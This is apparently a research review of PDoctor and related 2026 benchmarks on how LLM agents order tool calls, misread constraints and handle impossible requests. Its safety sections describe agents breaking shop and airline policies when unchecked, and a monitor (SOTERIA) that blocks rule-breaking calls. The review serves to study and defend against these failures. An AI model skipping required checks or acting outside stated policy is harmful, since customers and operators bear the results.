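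*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) found that rewording a question changes whether a model answers correctly more often than repeating the question does. When the models always chose the likeliest next word, repeating a question changed whether the answer was judged correct in only 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. With random sampling, five attempts were 1 to 10 percentage points more likely to include a correct answer when each used a different wording than when all used the same one. These results suggest that wording has a real but fairly small effect. *Brittlebench* (2026) treats its own estimate of that effect as an upper bound because random variation between runs can inflate it. The shares of errors that PDoctor attributes to word choice are also best read as upper bounds.

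The order in which PDoctor tests possible causes also biases its results, because it attributes each error entirely to the first change that fixes it. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) shows that testing one possible cause at a time can't divide responsibility when a failure requires two causes together. For example, if an agent fails only when an odd preposition appears with an unfamiliar occupation, changing either one would fix the error, but PDoctor always records the wording as the cause because it changes the wording first.

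By contrast, PDoctor attributes an error to the constraints when it finds no other cause. An agent that is bad at a whole class of problems will fail every new version of a test, so PDoctor will attribute its error to the constraints. The share of errors attributed to constraints would therefore rise in the extended tests even if no particular set of constraints was especially difficult. For example, PDoctor attributed 45% of the errors made by ReAct with GPT-4 to constraints, but most of that agent's errors were failed tool calls, which new wording is unlikely to fix.

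A better procedure would run the original request as often as each changed version, say 20 times each, and compare the success rates. This would take more runs, but it would give the original request as many chances to succeed by luck as each changed version.

### Planning or reading?

Ji and colleagues say that keeping the requests simple and giving each task its own tool guarantees that any failure can be "solely attributed to an error in the planning module". The basic results support part of this claim. Tool calls rarely failed, so the agents could nearly always operate the tools.

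It is much less clear that the agents understood the sentences. If an agent had extracted the constraints correctly but failed to solve the puzzle, replacing "behind" with "after" should make no difference, because the puzzle would be the same. Yet rewording or rewriting the sentences removed between 46% and 62% of the errors in the basic tests. Even allowing generously for luck, this suggests that many of the agents' mistakes came from reading rather than planning.

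Other research makes this plausible. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?*, tested whether models including GPT-4 could order the events in a text and avoid contradictions, such as placing one event both before and after another. They concluded that the models did not track time consistently in stories. Kim and Hwang (2025), in *Counterfactual-Consistency Prompting for Relative Temporal Understanding in Large Language Models*, report that models often get "before" and "after" the wrong way round. PDoctor's requests consist almost entirely of such relations, and many name the later task first, as in "diagnosis comes after the status check". Leaving *K* aside, the paper doesn't report whether those sentences caused more errors.

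The requests may also cause some of the errors. An agent could read an ambiguous relative clause reasonably and still make an error that disappears when PDoctor rewrites the sentence.

Agents succeed less often as more tasks are added, but this doesn't show whether they misread the request or planned badly, because either could cause the drop. An agent that misread one clause in ten but made no planning errors would understand all seven clauses of a long request only 48% of the time. Reading and planning may also not be separate steps in an LLM, which may choose a tool without first forming a list of constraints.

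The distinction still matters for fixing the errors. If an agent understands the constraints but can't find a valid order, a solver such as Z3 can find one for it. If the agent misreads the constraints, the solver will receive the wrong ones and return a wrong plan. Researchers could separate the two causes by giving the agents the same puzzles in symbols, such as *a*₁ < *a*₂, and counting how many errors remained. Ji and colleagues do not report such a test.

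## Do the findings hold for newer agents, and what do they mean for safety?

Ji and colleagues expected PDoctor to be easy to run on other models, but nobody appears to have published such a run. Estimates of how newer agents would do therefore rely on other tests, each of which shares only some of PDoctor's features. Together, these tests suggest that newer models plan far better but are still affected by wording and still fail to recognize many impossible tasks.

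### Planning from a formal description

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2026) tested LLMs on 360 problems based on those of a 2023 competition for planning programs. The problems covered eight domains, including stacking blocks, transporting goods and pushing boxes around a grid. The researchers generated new problems so that the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. The models had to write out the whole plan without using tools, and a program checked that every step was possible and that the plan reached the goal. For comparison, the researchers gave three classical planners, which search for plans systematically, 30 minutes per problem.

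In a second version of the problems, random strings replaced the names of all actions and objects. This change makes no difference to a classical planner. The table gives the number of problems solved.

| Solver | Original names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

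Some of these problems involve hundreds of blocks, and the models found valid plans more than 200 steps long. The puzzles in PDoctor's basic tests are easy by comparison. An agent that has understood the constraints can solve any of them without backtracking, by repeatedly choosing a task that doesn't have to wait for an unfinished one. GPT-3.5 reached its limit at four tasks and GPT-4 at eight. It would be surprising if a model that can plan hundreds of steps ahead still had trouble finding a valid order for so few tasks.

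The random names show how much the models rely on familiar words. With them, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer, but its written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the domains from their structure alone, which might have let it draw on similar problems from its training. However, it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

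Corrêa and colleagues gave the models each problem in a formal planning language, which leaves no room for misreading. Their results therefore provide little evidence about the other likely source of errors in PDoctor's tests, which is misreading the English sentences. The models also needed far more computing power than the classical planners, which run on a single processor core and typically solve these problems within seconds.

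### Reading the request

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to PDoctor's conditions. The researchers gave models requests in ordinary language and a list of tools, and asked for a complete plan of tool calls. GPT-4o's plans were correct 19.5% of the time and GPT-5's 74.5%. The researchers sorted the errors into six types. Logic errors, which include steps in an impossible order and missing prerequisites, appeared in 36% of GPT-4o's plans but only 6% of GPT-5's. Violations of stated constraints fell less, from 44% to 16%, and were GPT-5's most common error. An LLM judged the plans, which is less reliable than a mechanical check, but the improvement is large.

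Wording still affects some newer models. *SCHEDBench* (2026) tested LLMs on scheduling problems written in English. Changing only the order in which the text listed the constraints shifted the violation rate by a median of 4.5 percentage points across the models. For five models, including GPT-5.4, the shift was larger than random variation between runs would explain. Moving a problem to a different setting, much as PDoctor moves a request from one occupation to another, had a median effect of 3.1 points, but it made some problems easier and others harder.

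*SCHEDBench* reports how far the error rate moved, so these smaller figures are not directly comparable with PDoctor's. PDoctor attributed 28% to 50% of the errors in its basic tests to the choice of words because that share disappeared after rewording.

### Acting one step at a time

An LLM that writes good plans may still act badly. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four LLMs 50 tasks described in English, such as moving patients between hospital beds. Each task had a formal model, hidden from the LLM, that determined whether each action was possible. In one condition, the LLM wrote the whole plan in advance. In the other, it acted through tools, some that changed the situation and some that only reported on it. An action that was impossible at that moment ended the run.

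GPT-4o had the best result for planning in advance, solving 31 of the 40 solvable tasks (78%) when prompted to reason first. It also had the best result for acting step by step, solving 16 of 40 (40%). Acting did not have to be harder, because an agent could work out the full plan first and then carry it out. Agents could also inspect the situation along the way, and their instructions advised this when they were unsure, but they did so before only 7% of their actions.

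This suggests another possible cause for some of the errors PDoctor found. Its basic requests also let an agent settle the whole order of calls before making the first one, but the agents may have chosen one call at a time. Ji and colleagues did not ask the models to write out an order for the same requests, so their results can't show how many errors came from choosing call by call and how many from misreading or poor planning.

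The 40% figure is not a guide to newer agents, because Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues used models that were not trained in long reasoning (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Gemini 2.0). They wanted to test prompting methods that other researchers had designed for such models.

### Impossible requests

PDoctor discards any sentence that would make a request impossible, so its tests don't penalise an agent for attempting every request. Ten of the 50 tasks in Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' study had no solution. In one kind, the researchers removed the only truck from the city where a delivery had to arrive. The models recognised that a task was impossible in just 32 of 360 attempts (9%). They wrongly claimed that no plan existed in only one of 1,440 runs on solvable tasks.

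Newer models are better at refusing impossible requests in some cases. In tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5 refused 75% of requests that lacked a necessary tool, while GPT-4o refused only 30%. GPT-5 also planned much better than GPT-4o, but it was little better at recognizing contradictory requirements, refusing 80% of such requests compared with GPT-4o's 78%. When requests lacked necessary information, GPT-5 refused only 40%.

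A contradiction in the text is probably easier to notice than a missing truck, which matters only once the model has thought through the whole delivery. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible explanation in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*. They asked 11 open models 1,040 planning questions and analysed the answers with a statistical method from educational testing. Two separate abilities best explained the results. Larger models, and models that reasoned for longer, were better at judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, but hardly any better at judging whether a goal is reachable. The largest models tested had 27 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for the strongest commercial ones.

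PDoctor could test this with little extra work, by giving agents the contradictory requests that it now throws away.

### Tracing failures to their causes

PDoctor looks for the cause of an error by changing the request until the agent succeeds. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead tries to reproduce the error. After a failure, an LLM proposes a cause, and the system builds new tasks that keep the suspected cause but change the subject, the data or the file format. If the agent makes the same mistake in at least two thirds of the new tasks, the researchers treat it as a general habit of the agent. This shows that the mistake recurs, but to show that the suspected cause triggers it, the researchers would also need to test the agent on similar tasks without that cause.

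The researchers collected 1,244 failures from 22 combinations of model and agent software. In one recurring pattern, the agent repeatedly planned a necessary call but never made it. This supports judging agents by their calls, as PDoctor does, and ignoring what they write about their plans.

In *CAM* (Lyu, Ji and colleagues, 2026), Wang's group also studied systems in which several LLM agents write a program together and pass each other documents such as requirements and designs. They examined 100 failed runs of one such system, MetaGPT, and traced 83 to a flaw in one of these documents. When they corrected the flaw by hand and reran the system, 78 of the 83 succeeded.

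This is better evidence that agents are "error amplifiers" than anything in the PDoctor paper. However, some runs might have succeeded on a second attempt without the correction. The other 17 failures came from stopping too early or going on too long, and six of those runs succeeded when the researchers simply had the system redo the stage where it went wrong.

PDoctor generates its own questions, so it can check whether an answer is correct. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) covers cases with no answer key by checking a model's answers against each other. It tested models on what simulated household robots, robotic arms and drones see as they move. If a model's answers place a chair east of a table and the table east of a door, they should also place the chair east of the door. Six models, including GPT-5, averaged between 0.44 and 0.52 on a scale where 1 means no inconsistencies.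 Five people averaged 0.96 on a sample of the same tests. Unlike PDoctor's checks, this method would pass a model whose answers are consistent but wrong.

### Why order matters for safety

PDoctor tests competence on harmless requests. It does not test whether an agent would refuse a harmful request or whether it pursues aims of its own. It also does not test resistance to attacks, such as a hostile instruction hidden in a web page, because its basic mock tools return only a success message. An agent could pass every PDoctor test and still do badly on all of these. Passing does not show that an agent has good intentions, since a malicious agent would also need to put its steps in the right order.

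Many safety rules specify the order in which an agent must do things. For example, before cancelling a booking, an airline's agent must check that the customer has not already flown part of it. Similarly, an agent must look up a booking before refunding it, and back up data before deleting it. An agent that confuses the order of actions is unlikely to follow such rules reliably, even if its goals are good.

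*PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a customer in a simulated shop who wanted to return a hose and a backpack and exchange a pair of hiking boots from the same order, and who preferred the exchange if only one was possible. An agent using GPT-4.1 filed the return first, which changed the order's status from "delivered" to "return requested", so the shop's system rejected the exchange. The agent still passed the benchmark's official check of its actions because it had made both calls. PDoctor would catch an error like this only if the request had stated which action to take first, because its basic mock tools accept calls in any sequence.

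Real rules also tend to require more than a particular order of actions. The airline rule requires a check that comes earlier, concerns the same booking, and finds that no flight has been flown. PDoctor's grammar can express only the first of these conditions.

Agents may also skip a check. *MANTRA*, which tests whether agents follow a written manual, found that 58% of the checks that agents failed involved a required call they never made. In another 18%, an ordering rule referred to a missing call. Only 2% involved the right calls in the wrong order. In PDoctor's basic tests, by contrast, wrong order accounted for at least 91% of errors within the agents' limits. This makes sense because PDoctor's requests name every task and tell the agent to do them all. A good score on PDoctor would therefore not show that an agent remembers to make a check that only the manual mentions.

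### Checking plans before they run

Ji and colleagues suggest using PDoctor's failed tests to train models, since Z3 can identify which constraints a plan broke. They also consider repairing plans during use, by extracting the constraints from a user's request and having Z3 find a valid order.

They doubted that this would work for everyday requests. An LLM might miss some constraints or extract ones that contradict each other. The constraints may also be scattered across the request, the tools' names and descriptions, and the messages the tools return.

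*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this difficulty by extracting rules once per domain instead of once per request. It covers airline bookings, retail orders, and work with files and documents. In each domain, an LLM drafted formal rules from the written policy and the tool descriptions. People then checked the rules against the policy clause by clause and added missing ones. For each domain, this took a few hours and produced between 24 and 41 rules.

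For each request, the agent writes a plan in a small programming language that allows for branches, such as cancelling a booking only if it is less than 24 hours old. A verification program checks that no path through the plan can break a rule or get stuck. If it finds a fault, the agent can revise the plan up to eight times. Then, as the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the log of earlier calls and blocks it if it would break a rule. PDoctor checks its log in a similar way, but only after the agent has finished.

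He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks, and none of them broke a rule when using Soteria. With other safeguards or none, the best any model did in any domain was to avoid violations in 93% of tasks. The table shows the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four.

| Domain | Finished, no safeguards | Finished without breaking a rule, no safeguards | Finished without breaking a rule, Soteria |
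|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 90.4% |
| Files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 18.6% |

A model much newer than GPT-4 still broke rules of this kind when nothing stopped it. In the airline and retail tasks, a verified plan also helped it finish more of the work. In the file tasks, however, the model finished fewer tasks overall with the safeguard.

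The perfect record is partly by design, because the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used to count violations. It shows that the monitor can block violations of those rules, but not that the rules cover the whole policy. He and colleagues found incorrect and missing rules while auditing their results. The monitor also prevented most of the violations. In airline tests with two smaller models, verifying plans in advance reduced violations only from 13 to 10 and from 27 to 24, and adding the monitor brought both counts to zero.

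This approach suits a business whose rules stay the same from one customer to the next. It is much harder to apply when the constraints come from the user and change with every request, as they do in PDoctor, because nobody will spend hours checking the translation of a request that an agent carries out once. A solver could still prove that the extracted constraints contradict each other, which would give the agent a reason to ask the user before acting, but this also depends on a correct translation.

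Fixed rules could solve only part of the problem with the hiking boots order. The shop could record in advance that an accepted return rules out a later exchange, and a verifier could then warn the agent that it may have to choose. But the customer's preference between the two appeared only in their message, so the agent would still have to read that message correctly.
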